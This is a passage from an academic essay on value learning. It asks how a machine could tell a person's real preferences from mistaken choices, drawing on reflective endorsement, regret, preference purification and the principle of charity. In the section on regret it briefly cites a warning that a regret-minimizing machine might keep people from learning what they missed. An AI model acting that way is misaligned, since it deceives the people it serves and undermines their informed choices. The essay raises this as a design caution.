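Individual learning gives a better reason to assume that people are resource-rational, because people adjust their procedures to what they themselves find rewarding. Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that people come closer to resource rationality as they gain experience of an environment. A value learner can therefore put more trust in the assumption for decisions that a person makes often and whose results soon become clear, such as which queue to join at the supermarket. It has less reason to trust the assumption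 for choosing a career, which most people do only a few times, or for deciding whether to practise an instrument or watch a video, because the benefit of practice comes slowly and the video is enjoyable at once.

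## The person's own reflective endorsement

All the standards considered so far hold Ana to a rule that somebody else chose, such as the axioms of expected utility or the priority of a patient self. Another option is to let Ana judge her own choices, so that a choice is a mistake if she would withdraw it after getting better information or thinking it through. Her approval of a choice under those conditions is her reflective endorsement. The proposed versions of this standard differ in who does the reflecting and how much it may change her.

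### From corrected wants to imagined advisers

The economist John Harsanyi held that what is good for a person ultimately depends only on her own wants and preferences. He meant her true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. The preferences she shows in her actual choices can differ from these because they may rest on errors.

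In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for criticizing desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody may reward her, use evaluative language or relax her first, because these could introduce someone else's values. A desire is irrational if it would not survive the procedure, and rational otherwise.

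Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if it was learned so early and so firmly that no fact can shift it. Sennett objects that this includes the desire of someone who eats compulsively while fully aware of the danger, and suggests a third category for desires that facts don't affect. A value learner needs a category like this, because a person's desire can persist however much they learn, even if they don't approve of it.

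Peter Railton's version, from 1986, relies on the advice of an idealized self. He asks what a fully informed version of a person, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual person to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains the reliance on advice with the case of an uneducated labourer. If the labourer had learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems, he would want a hard problem to work on, but that has little to do with what is good for him as he is. On Railton's version, his informed self may want such a problem and still recommend something else for the actual labourer.

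Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account uses only attitudes the person already has. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as a video. A higher-order desire is about her own desires, such as wanting not to be moved by her desire for videos. Frankfurt used this distinction to separate an unwilling addict from a willing one, though both take the drug.

However, a desire about desires is still a desire. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) cites Michael Smith's argument that if reasons come only from what people want, nothing favours a second-order desire over a stronger first-order one. Appealing to a third-order desire repeats the problem. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question about it arises for her.

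The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a test of rationality that anyone can carry out. A person is shown an analysis of her choices, without any new facts about the world, and asked whether she wants to change them. If she is comfortable with them, they are rational for her, whichever axiom they violate. By this test, the Allais choices were a mistake for Savage, who changed his mind, but not for someone who understands his argument and is still comfortable with them.

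In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, insofar as their wishes would then agree.

### Observed and imagined reflection

Frankfurt and Gilboa appeal to reactions that a person can have now. An observer can ask Ana which of her desires she approves of, or show her a record of her evenings and note which choices she takes back. Harsanyi, Railton and Yudkowsky appeal to the reactions a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, which nobody ever will. Brandt's procedure is between the two, since a therapist could begin it but never finish it.

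Ana's actual answer may be hasty or meant to please, but a learner can observe it. To predict what she would say after ideal reflection, the learner needs a model of how her attitudes would change as she learned and thought. Two such models can fit every occasion on which she has reconsidered something and still predict different final views. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in choices therefore also affects predictions of what she would endorse after ideal reflection.

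Actual reflection is limited because people have time to review only a few of their choices and never discover some of their mistakes. A learner could combine actual reflection with prediction by having Ana review twenty evenings and predicting what she would say about the rest. Ana could then check some of those predictions, whereas nobody could check a prediction of what she would say after a thousand years of thought.

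### Why the person's approval carries authority

If a machine discards one of Ana's choices, she can fairly ask whose standard the choice failed to meet, and under reflective endorsement that standard is her own. The machine can still offer her the other standards as suggestions. It doesn't have to decide whether Buchak or the orthodox theory is right about risk before it serves someone who makes the Allais choices, because it can explain both views and ask which one the person endorses.

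Reflective endorsement also explains which corrections seem acceptable. The walker who set off for a closed café would be glad if a machine sent her to an open one, but most chess players would not want a machine to take over their moves.

Reflective endorsement still assumes that what a person says on reflection is authoritative. This assumption is normative, but most people already make it about themselves.

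In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch challenged the idealized versions by asking why, if a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, we shouldn't use the attitudes she actually has. People repair a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to repair it. Improving Ana's attitudes similarly seems to assume that there is already a fact about what is good for her.

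Sobel replies that the person needs information so that she responds to the option itself. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though she would love it. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a careful tester has her clean her palate between flavours and varies their order, so that leftover toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. The tester needs no prior view about which flavour should win. This is a good answer where reflection only shows the person what she is choosing, but it is less convincing where reflection changes the person who responds.

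### Whether one adviser can grasp every life

Some choices are about what kind of person to become. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, describes the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. One normally has to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. Rosati argues that an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

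Sobel had reached a similar conclusion in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and called the full-information approach unworkable. Descriptions can't convey everything about a life, so the adviser would have to live each one. If it remembered the earlier lives, it couldn't experience a sheltered life as someone who had known nothing else would. If it forgot each life before starting the next and recalled them all at the end, it would have conflicting verdicts and no agreed way to weigh them.

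An online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, *Against utilitarianism*, traces much of its force to the premise that the adviser must never err. It also describes several replies:

- Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives in pairs and accepts a roughly accurate ranking, since people compare ice creams no better than that.
- Gerald Beaulieu argues that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate opposed points of view.
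- Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to take up the viewpoint of a life in order to assess it.

Norlin points out that Rosati's argument applies only to an adviser who knows everything about the options, not to one who knows as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. That seems right for value learning, which mostly concerns choices much smaller than a whole life. Ana, for example, has already spent evenings in both ways and remembers them.

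Rosati's other argument is that a person may not care what her adviser wants. For example, an adviser needs empathy to understand how a person's blunt remarks hurt her friends, but if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care about the adviser's wishes. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like her to. A related objection is that people's ideals can conflict with what currently motivates them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers it by counting those ideals among their motivations. The adviser's wish is then partly the blunt speaker's own if she would like to be kinder, but Rosati's objection still applies if she wouldn't.

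The adviser also needs a standard for deciding what to advise. Shemmer imagines an informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual counterpart. That would show that the adviser is perverse, not that hard work is good for the counterpart. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent is circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was meant to define what is good for someone.

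Shemmer requires instead that the adviser be able to justify the advice, at least to someone whom the person has good reason to trust. Suppose the informed self has undergone a religious conversion that was consistent with the facts but did not follow from them. That self can't justify recommending the conversion to someone who has not been through it. Shemmer thinks that even this version clashes with ordinary ideas of well-being. Others still defend the general approach. Fumagalli (2025), for example, answers five objections from economics and the philosophy of science in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Whatever its merits as a theory of well-being, Shemmer's requirement is sensible for a machine, because a machine that can't explain a correction to Ana or to anyone she trusts has little basis for predicting that she would endorse it.

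### How information arrives

David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that facts have to be put into words, pictures or numbers, and that the same fact can move a person differently depending on the form. Ana could hear that she watches videos on about 255 evenings a year, or that she usually gives herself a couple of hours' rest after work. Both could be true, but the first would probably make her less happy with her evenings. Brandt asked for the most vivid presentation, but there may not be a single most vivid one.

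One reply is to present the facts in several ways and count only the reactions that stay the same. This works when a person's view is firm, but if her reactions change with the presentation, she has no settled view for the learner to find.

The order of reflection can matter too. Suppose Ana's attitude lies on a scale from −1, wholly in favour of videos, to 1, wholly in favour of the piano, and starts at 0. She reads one essay in praise of discipline and one in praise of rest, and each moves her halfway from her current attitude to its own end of the scale. If she reads about discipline first, she moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25, favouring videos. If she reads about rest first, she ends at 0.25, favouring the piano. If she keeps rereading them alternately, she settles into a cycle between 1/3 and −1/3, so her view still depends on which essay she read last.

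A Bayesian who received the same evidence in a different order would reach the same beliefs. Ana could also keep the order from mattering by giving every reading equal weight, which would leave her at 0 either way. But she would still have to decide whether to weigh the essays equally, and nobody knows how closely real people's values resemble this example.

A person can know in advance how reflection would change them and still not know whether to trust the process. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no false statements or logical errors. He now regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it he would call it a revelation. Ideal reflection would make him an egoist if it includes reading everything, but if he may skip the novel, someone has to decide which books a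 person may skip.

### Too many idealized selves

Full information is also more than any human could hold. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns the present Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but the other version assures him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts there is a fact about whether that version has seen something precious or its values have simply become alien.

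Idealization has to do more than supply facts. One of Carlsmith's characters, Alfred, looks after a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, and learning the truth would correct him. Another, Harriet, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want it. She isn't missing any fact, so someone has to decide whether the ideal Harriet keeps the desire or the wish to be rid of it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among procedures for idealizing a person:

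1. **By the facts alone.** These don't show how much weight to give simple principles over particular intuitions, or calm moods over passionate ones.
2. **By the person's present attitudes.** She may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to do. She also loses the chance to discover that her favoured way of reflecting was a mistake.
3. **By her idealized attitudes.** This is circular, and almost any procedure can pass the test. If brainwashing turned someone into a fanatic, the fanatic would approve of the brainwashing.

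Adding more checks doesn't settle which idealized reasoner to use as the standard. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would be a good judge, a hundred copies thinking for a million years would seem to be a better one.

Different procedures might still agree on some questions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so a life of eating bricks would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about much else. A learner could use such agreement and treat the remaining questions as open. It could also idealize the person in small steps, getting her approval for each step before taking the next. She would at least understand each step, but a long series of them could still lead to a result she would now reject.

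Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are advisers, and that the actual person has to decide which of them to listen to. If he is right, a machine can't always discover what a person would endorse, because on some matters there is no answer until she chooses. In those cases, the machine would have to let her decide or make the choice itself.

### Regret as evidence

Regret is a form of reflection that people do without being asked. Armstrong proposed giving a learner the normative assumption that people report their values correctly when they express regret.

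In Armstrong's example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. If he gets the sword, he says he is happy with his gift, and if he gets the iPhone, he says he is unhappy. Let *w* be how much more he values having the sword than having the iPhone. Let *x* be how much more he values saying "happy" than saying "unhappy" when he has the sword, and *y* the same when he has the iPhone. His words then fit two planners:

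- A rational planner, if x ≥ 0 ≥ y.
- An anti-rational planner, which always picks what he values least, if x ≤ 0 ≤ y.

Neither condition restricts *w*, because he didn't choose the gift. His words don't rule out that he wants the iPhone and just enjoys complaining about it. Assuming that his regret is accurate adds the constraint *w* ≥ 0, which means he likes the sword at least as much as the iPhone.

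The anti-rational planner still fits. It describes a man who wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but fails completely at lying. To exclude him, Armstrong lets the man influence which gift he gets. If he keeps trying to get the sword and keeps saying he prefers it, a planner that is anti-rational about everything no longer fits. A planner that is rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech still fits, but it is more complex than one that is rational about both. Simplicity can favor the fully rational planner here, though it could not with choices alone, because the assumption about regret has already determined which gift he prefers.

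The weakness is that expressed regret is often inaccurate. Someone thanking a formal but beloved relative for an iPhone will say he is delighted whether or not he is. A learner therefore has to know when people mean what they say, and if that requires a long list of special cases, the hypothesis is no longer simple and loses its advantage. Armstrong also warns that using regret alone could produce a machine that merely minimizes regret, which it might do by ensuring that people never found out what they had missed.

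Asking people whether their regret was sincere doesn't solve the problem because, as Armstrong points out in the follow-up post *Normative assumptions*, the answers come from people with the same biases. Armstrong also distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own action. A person who loses a sensible bet may be sorry about the result without thinking she chose badly. Regret about the action, such as "Why didn't I stop to think?", is better evidence of a mistake.

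In the follow-up, Armstrong explains why people call some influences biases. When a random number changes what someone will pay for a product, almost everyone calls it a bias. If the seller's insults have the same effect, people are less sure, and if the whole exchange will be broadcast, paying less seems rational. The change in behaviour could be identical each time, but people judge it by whether they think the cause is worth caring about. Armstrong therefore suggests that developers first pick out the emotions and the stories about ourselves that matter, train a system to recognize them, and only then let it interpret what people say. He concedes that these stories are inconsistent.

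### Enduring values and passing preferences

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that phrases like "full information" depend on judgements about what is good for people, which come from outside the theory of preferences. They would rather make those judgements openly, by deciding in advance what form a value has to take. A system could then separate enduring values from addictions, fads and social pressure.

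One of their examples is a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they were paying attention to whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience, or connect the choice to her own faith and conscience.

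Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation would become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

This is actual reflection, which people can evidently do in an interview. But the 89 percent figure measures whether people found a collective procedure fair, not whether the interviews found values each participant would still hold a month later. The interviewer may also have supplied some of the answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what a user would have said unprompted from what the system suggested and the user accepted.

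They also offer ways to tell whether a change in values is growth or drift. A new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it covers two values that used to conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the listener, which explains when each matters. These tests are useful because a person can apply them without imagining an ideal adviser.

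The test under this standard is whether the person approves of acting on a preference. How long the preference lasts is a poor guide on its own, because a compulsion can last for decades and a wish to watch a friend's film tonight may be entirely the person's own even though it will be gone tomorrow.

### What Ana says

Nobody can work out from Ana's record which evenings she would endorse, so someone has to ask her. Suppose she looks through the ten evenings and gives these answers:

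| Evenings | What she says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three with videos | She felt worn out and is glad she rested | Correct |
| Four with videos | She meant to watch one and then practise | Mistaken |
| Two with the piano | She enjoyed them | Correct |
| One with the piano | She practised to put off phoning her sister | Mistaken |

None of the earlier standards could have divided the evenings this way, because nothing an observer could see distinguishes them.

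Her answers also show that the result depends on how a learner treats the choices she withdrew. If it only discards those five choices, three video evenings and two piano evenings remain, so videos still seem to be ahead. If it also counts the four withdrawn video evenings in favour of the piano, the piano leads by six to three. It would be better to infer that she prefers a video when she is worn out and the piano otherwise, but a machine would have to ask how she felt before acting on that.

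She might answer differently on another day. Suppose she always takes back her choices on the four evenings when she meant to practise, whether someone asks her at breakfast or just after a video. Suppose also that she calls the three restful evenings lazy after talking to her piano teacher and well spent after talking to a friend. The four choices are then mistakes by her own standard, but she has not yet made up her mind about the other three, so a learner that reported a verdict on them would be inventing it.

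## Whether inconsistent choices hide a settled preference

Ana may have a settled preference about her three restful evenings, and her verdict may change only because talking to her teacher or her friend distorts it. Many behavioural economists explain inconsistent choices this way and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have had without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this reconstruction preference purification, a name they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that there is often no settled preference to reconstruct.

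Some mistakes are easy to identify. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers don't buy from the cheapest one, and it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less. Other cases have no such clear standard. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it. Students who chose between a mug and money valued it at a median of only $3.12, although both groups could go home with the same things. Already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show which price is the mistake.

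### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging people towards better choices, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. According to Infante and colleagues, this standard treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell. The shell causes mistakes by giving the agent poor information, calculating badly or failing to carry out its decisions.

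To test this picture, they imagine Joe, who eats in a cafeteria that sells cream cake and fruit. He picks whichever is displayed more prominently on the counter, and would pay slightly extra for it. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should not depend on where the cake is.

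SuperReasoner knows that a cake's position has no bearing on its value, so he can't judge it better than fruit when it is at the front of the counter and worse when it is at the back. But he may be unable to judge either one better. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts don't determine how to weigh health against pleasure. He also shares Joe's feelings, which incline him towards whatever is at the front. If reasoning doesn't settle which is better, he can follow that inclination without making an error in reasoning, so his choices can vary with the display just as Joe's do.

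If a fully rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference, perhaps arbitrarily, wherever his reasons didn't settle the choice. Nobody could discover Joe's preference that way, because Joe has not invented one. Infante and colleagues also deny that money pumps prove the need for a complete ranking. Someone who refuses every exchange, whatever she starts with, can't lose money to a trader, yet her choices don't fit any ranking that ignores what she already has. She also misses good trades, but her example shows that a person can avoid exploitation without having a preference between every two options.

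The argument shows that sound reasoning can fail to settle a choice, but not how often this happens. If Joe chose cake because a pillar hid the fruit, SuperReasoner would look behind the pillar, and SuperReasoner's choice would reveal something about what Joe wants.

### Looking for the inner agent in psychology

Psychologists can explain some inconsistent choices without a hidden true preference, though they might still find something in the mind that forms consistent preferences. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, examines a field experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they were hungrier when they chose, even with the delivery time held constant. Hunger draws attention to the energy in a Mars bar, while someone who has just eaten can more easily attend to the healthiness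 of an apple. The same process of weighing attributes produces both choices.

To call one of the choices a mistake, an observer has to know how much attention each attribute deserves. Giving them all equal attention doesn't work, because people can count attributes in different ways. Suppose the Mars bar is tastier and gives more energy, while the apple is healthier and more refreshing. Each has two advantages, but the apple has three if someone counts slimness separately from health. It would be circular to define correct attention as whatever would lead to the person's true preferences, because purification defines true preferences as the result of correct reasoning.

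Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues argue against treating the reflective system as the inner agent. The automatic system, they say, evolved earlier and uses the reflective one for help with hard problems. If the reflective system evolved for that role, it need not be able to rank every option by itself.

In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes Sunstein as saying that it is "psychologically fine" to suppose that people have prior preferences and fail to satisfy them through bias or lack of information. This is convincing when people lack information. Someone who orders what he thinks is a vegetarian pie plainly wanted one before he read the label. The idea is harder to defend when the cause is bias, because Sunstein needs a way to tell a biased weighing of attributes from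 an unbiased one.

### A formula for removing bias

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a way to do this in 2001. Their typical user is a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky options. The doctor fits the answers with cumulative prospect theory, in which people can give an outcome more or less weight than its actual probability. She then keeps the patient's utilities, replaces the weights with the actual probabilities, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

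To apply the method to the Allais gambles, suppose the patient assigns utility 0 to winning nothing, 1 to $1 million and 1.3 to $5 million. Suppose also that he gives a 99 percent chance a weight of 0.91, an 11 percent chance a weight of 0.19 and a 10 percent chance a weight of 0.18.

| | Value with his weights | Value with actual probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.91 + 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.96 | 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 1.02 |
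| Gamble 3 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.18 × 1.3 = 0.23 | 0.10 × 1.3 = 0.13 |

With his own weights, he makes the common choices of gambles 1 and 4. The doctor's correction would replace gamble 1 with gamble 2. The axioms alone don't determine which choice to reverse, so the method adds something to them.

Infante and colleagues ask what mistake the patient is supposed to have made. He chose as if he had false beliefs about the probabilities, but the survey included the probabilities, and he would repeat them correctly if asked. For gambles without losses, the formula is also the same as Buchak's, with the weights in place of her function r. The doctor therefore removes as a bias what Buchak defends as a reasonable attitude to risk.

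They would not object if the doctor said only that she was fitting untidy data to a model she needs to use. An economist who maps unemployment has to give every job seeker one home address, even people with two homes or none, but doesn't claim to have discovered where those people really live. Similarly, a machine could use a tidied utility function to make a decision it can't avoid, but shouldn't report that function as what the person wanted all along.

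### What matters to Joe

Hausman replied that purification does not require an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, these facts are evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Observers can use this evidence without describing a mental process that ranks cake against fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond by describing Joe in more detail. He values health and appearance, but also small pleasures, and he thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. He regrets eating the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money for cake and having to settle for fruit. If asked which setting brings out his true self, Joe might give different answers depending on which setting he was in.

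This answer works for Joe as described, who regrets different choices at different times. It doesn't refute Hausman's view in the case of someone who also regrets the cake in the cafeteria, even while eating it. Ana's four evenings of watching one video too many resemble this second case, since she takes those choices back even right after a video. Her three restful evenings are closer to Joe's case.

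Lukas Beck defends purification in *The econ within or the econ above* (2023) by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. A person is procedurally rational if she forms her attitudes by good reasoning, and structurally rational if her attitudes are coherent, however she formed them. Infante and colleagues look for a process that produces consistent preferences. Beck instead defines purified preferences as those of a structurally rational version of the person who is otherwise as similar to her as possible, and this version doesn't have to exist inside her.

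Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. He could become consistent by intending to choose fruit instead or by giving up his intention to stay healthy, and it isn't obvious which change is smaller. Beck thinks that giving up the health intention would often cause conflicts elsewhere, but accepts that different changes can still be equally small. In that case, Beck would break the tie with something most people believe about welfare, such as that health is usually good for a person.

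This is reasonable as a practical rule, and Beck doesn't let such beliefs outweigh the preferences of someone who is already consistent. However, the tie-breaker applies only when Joe's own attitudes don't settle the choice, so the verdict for fruit comes partly from other people. The Joe who makes room for small pleasures may also have no inconsistency to correct, because one slice of cake is compatible with a general aim of staying healthy. Dietrich and colleagues had considered a similar account of purified preferences and rejected it because, in their view, it doesn't capture what behavioural economists mean by a mistake.

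### A duty to be precise

Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that even if expected utility theory is right and people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, it doesn't follow that each person has a correct set of such preferences for others to find. Similarly, drivers in a new country ought to settle on one side of the road, but neither side is correct before they do.

Thoma's main example is someone looking for a flat:

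| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If she prefers whichever of two flats has more advantages, she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. To be consistent, she must change at least one of these preferences. Which one depends on how much commuting she would accept for more space or a nearby wood, and she may have no exact answer.

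Even a single desire can be too vague to settle what someone prefers. Suppose a woman who wants a tasteful flat is shown a long row of flats that runs from tacky to tasteful, where each differs from the next by something as small as a door handle. She doesn't care about the difference between any two neighbouring flats, but she prefers the last flat to the first. To be consistent, she has to prefer some flat in the row to the one before it, and her taste doesn't determine which.

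A machine that decides for her which choices are mistakes may correct her when she isn't acting against her interests. If she loses nothing by changing her mind between two flats, holding her to one of them does her no good. The machine's designers may also rely on their own values to make that decision without noticing. Thoma sees signs of this in economics, where writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and where the correction for prospect theory pushes people towards risk neutrality.

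Thoma describes two ways to avoid the fallacy. One is to fill the gaps openly with something other than the person's own interests, such as the public good, and submit that choice to democratic control. The other is to leave the ranking incomplete, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed. They set aside choices made when the person couldn't attend to or process the relevant information, then rank two options only if the person's remaining choices between them don't depend on circumstances such as the display. For Joe, neither cake nor fruit would rank above the other, but both could still rank above stale bread.

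A value learner could do the same by keeping every utility function that fits the evidence and acting only on rankings that all of them share. Its results would be less decisive, but Joe would still get cake or fruit instead of stale bread. It would also need to distinguish people who can't decide from people who don't mind. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) calls this task challenging and important for judging welfare, and approaches it with data from a laboratory experiment on choices without risk.

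Another option is to ask the person to make up her mind. Thoma considers this impractical for policies that affect large populations, but a machine that serves one person can do it. Her answer may create a preference instead of revealing one, so the machine can rely on it afterwards but shouldn't use it to reclassify her earlier choices as mistakes. In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) go further and judge a situation to be better when people are aware of more of the contexts in which they could face the choice. On this view, learning that he picks whatever is at the front would help Joe, whichever food he then chose.

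In *Permissible preference purification* (2024), Abrahamson accepts that true preferences may sometimes depend on context, but doesn't think economists should give them up as a standard. On this view, economists should find out why a particular choice changes with context, because the reason determines whether correcting the choice is permissible. This seems right in Joe's case. There is a mistake to correct if he takes the cake because he didn't notice the fruit, but not if he saw both and can't rank them. A record of his lunches looks the same in either case, so a learner would need other evidence, perhaps from pointing out the fruit and seeing what he does.

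### Charity in interpretation

Some philosophers would object to starting with Joe's preferences and only then asking how rational he is. Donald Davidson held that we can't work out what someone believes and wants without assuming that most of their attitudes are sensible and fit together, an assumption known as the principle of charity. Daniel Dennett similarly held that attributing beliefs and desires to something means treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will act like one.

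Suppose Joe walked away from fruit whenever he saw it, spat it out and paid to avoid it. An observer who said that Joe loved fruit but always acted against that love would not be using "love" in any recognizable sense. Charity therefore excludes the reversed planners, which fit behaviour as well as sensible planners do under Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. Charity is still a normative assumption, but it is hard to see how anyone could talk about values without it.

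The principle of charity can't settle whether Joe prefers cake or fruit, though. It requires Joe to make sense as a whole, and he does whether the cake is a lapse or a small pleasure. Davidson also allowed that a generally rational person can act irrationally, so an interpreter could judge every second lunch a mistake without violating the principle.

Stich (1990), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, objects that arguments against the possibility of widespread irrationality make believers rational by definition. If only a mostly rational creature can have beliefs, then a person who reasoned badly enough would have something else in her head, which we could call beliefs*. We could still ask whether the way she formed her beliefs* was good for her, and the definition wouldn't help us answer.

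### Judging a standard by its results

Philosophers have proposed choosing among ways of reasoning by reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their rules and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Stich argues in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* that this won't work. For instance, a gambler may be sure that red is due after a long run of black, and this rule may agree with all his judgements about roulette. The rule would then pass the test, even though he would keep losing money by following it.

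In his 1991 précis of the book, Stich also rejects judging a way of reasoning by whether it fits ordinary notions such as justification, or by whether it leads to truth. He prefers a pragmatic test of how well it brings about what people value, such as health, happiness and their children's welfare. This test appeals to designers of machines meant to help people, because it would compare ideal choosers by what happens to the people who follow them.

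A value learner, however, needs an ideal chooser in order to find out what people value. Suppose it tries the test on two of the earlier accounts of Ana's evenings. A machine that accepts plain noise plays a video every evening, and one that accepts hyperbolic discounting, with the patient self in charge, chooses the piano. With the utilities from each account, the average value of an evening is then:

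| Arrangement | If noise is right | If hyperbolic discounting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Video every evening | 4 | 4 |
| Piano every evening | 3.33 | 10 |
| Seven videos and three piano evenings in ten | 3.8 | 5.8 |

Under each account, the machine chose the arrangement that maximized the utility function it had just inferred, so each arrangement was bound to score best by its own account's measure. Good results by a standard's own measure are therefore no evidence for that standard.

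Part of the test avoids the circle. *The normativity of truth in cognitive evaluation* (2014) defends Stich against the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who argues that truth always has instrumental value because we need it to get whatever else we want. In *Epistemic Normativity*, Kornblith therefore argues that norms of reasoning can rest on people's desires and still apply to everyone. If he is roughly right, a learner can count false beliefs as a source of mistakes before it knows what a person wants. Someone walking to a closed café is better off knowing it is closed, whether she wants coffee, company or a chair. There are exceptions, such as a person who would rather not know the result of a medical test. True beliefs also don't settle how Joe should weigh pleasure against health.

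For such questions, the circle is vicious if the learner's only evidence about values is the choices it is trying to correct, but less serious if it has other evidence. Early thermometer makers couldn't check their instruments against the true temperature either, but they could compare instruments that worked on different principles. A learner can similarly compare what Ana chooses with how she feels the next morning, what she says about the evening and whether she keeps an arrangement once she is free to drop it. Each comparison needs its own normative assumption, but these assumptions can fail separately, so agreement among the comparisons is some evidence of what she values.

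A standard can also fail by its own measure when a machine acts on it. For example, a learner that treats the effort of thinking as an obstacle might supply a chess player with every move. If he then stops playing, and the learner infers that he valued working out the moves, its own estimate of his values counts against its policy. Agreement between a standard and its results is weaker evidence for the standard than conflict is against it, because a planner that assigns no value to anything would rate no result worse than another.

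Ana could try a month with the screen locked away in the evenings and a month without the lock, and then say which she would rather continue. If she chose the lock after both months, that would be evidence for the patient self beyond the original ten evenings. But a month of practice may also change her, because people tend to enjoy the piano more as they get better at it. If she preferred whichever arrangement she had just lived with, either standard would seem to succeed whenever the machine tried it.

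## Whether people see their own violations as mistakes

Gilboa's test of rationality can also be run as an experiment, by showing people that their choices break an axiom. If most people then changed their choices, the expected-utility standard and reflective endorsement would agree, and a value learner could enforce the axioms with people's approval. If people kept their choices, the learner would have to decide between the two standards.

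### The early experiments

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon tested whether business executives saw their own violations of decision theory as mistakes. According to the history in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), the executives made some choices, read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, and discussed them with MacCrimmon for about half an hour before they could revise their choices. Most choices fitted the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried about a demand effect, in which participants do what they think the experimenter wants.

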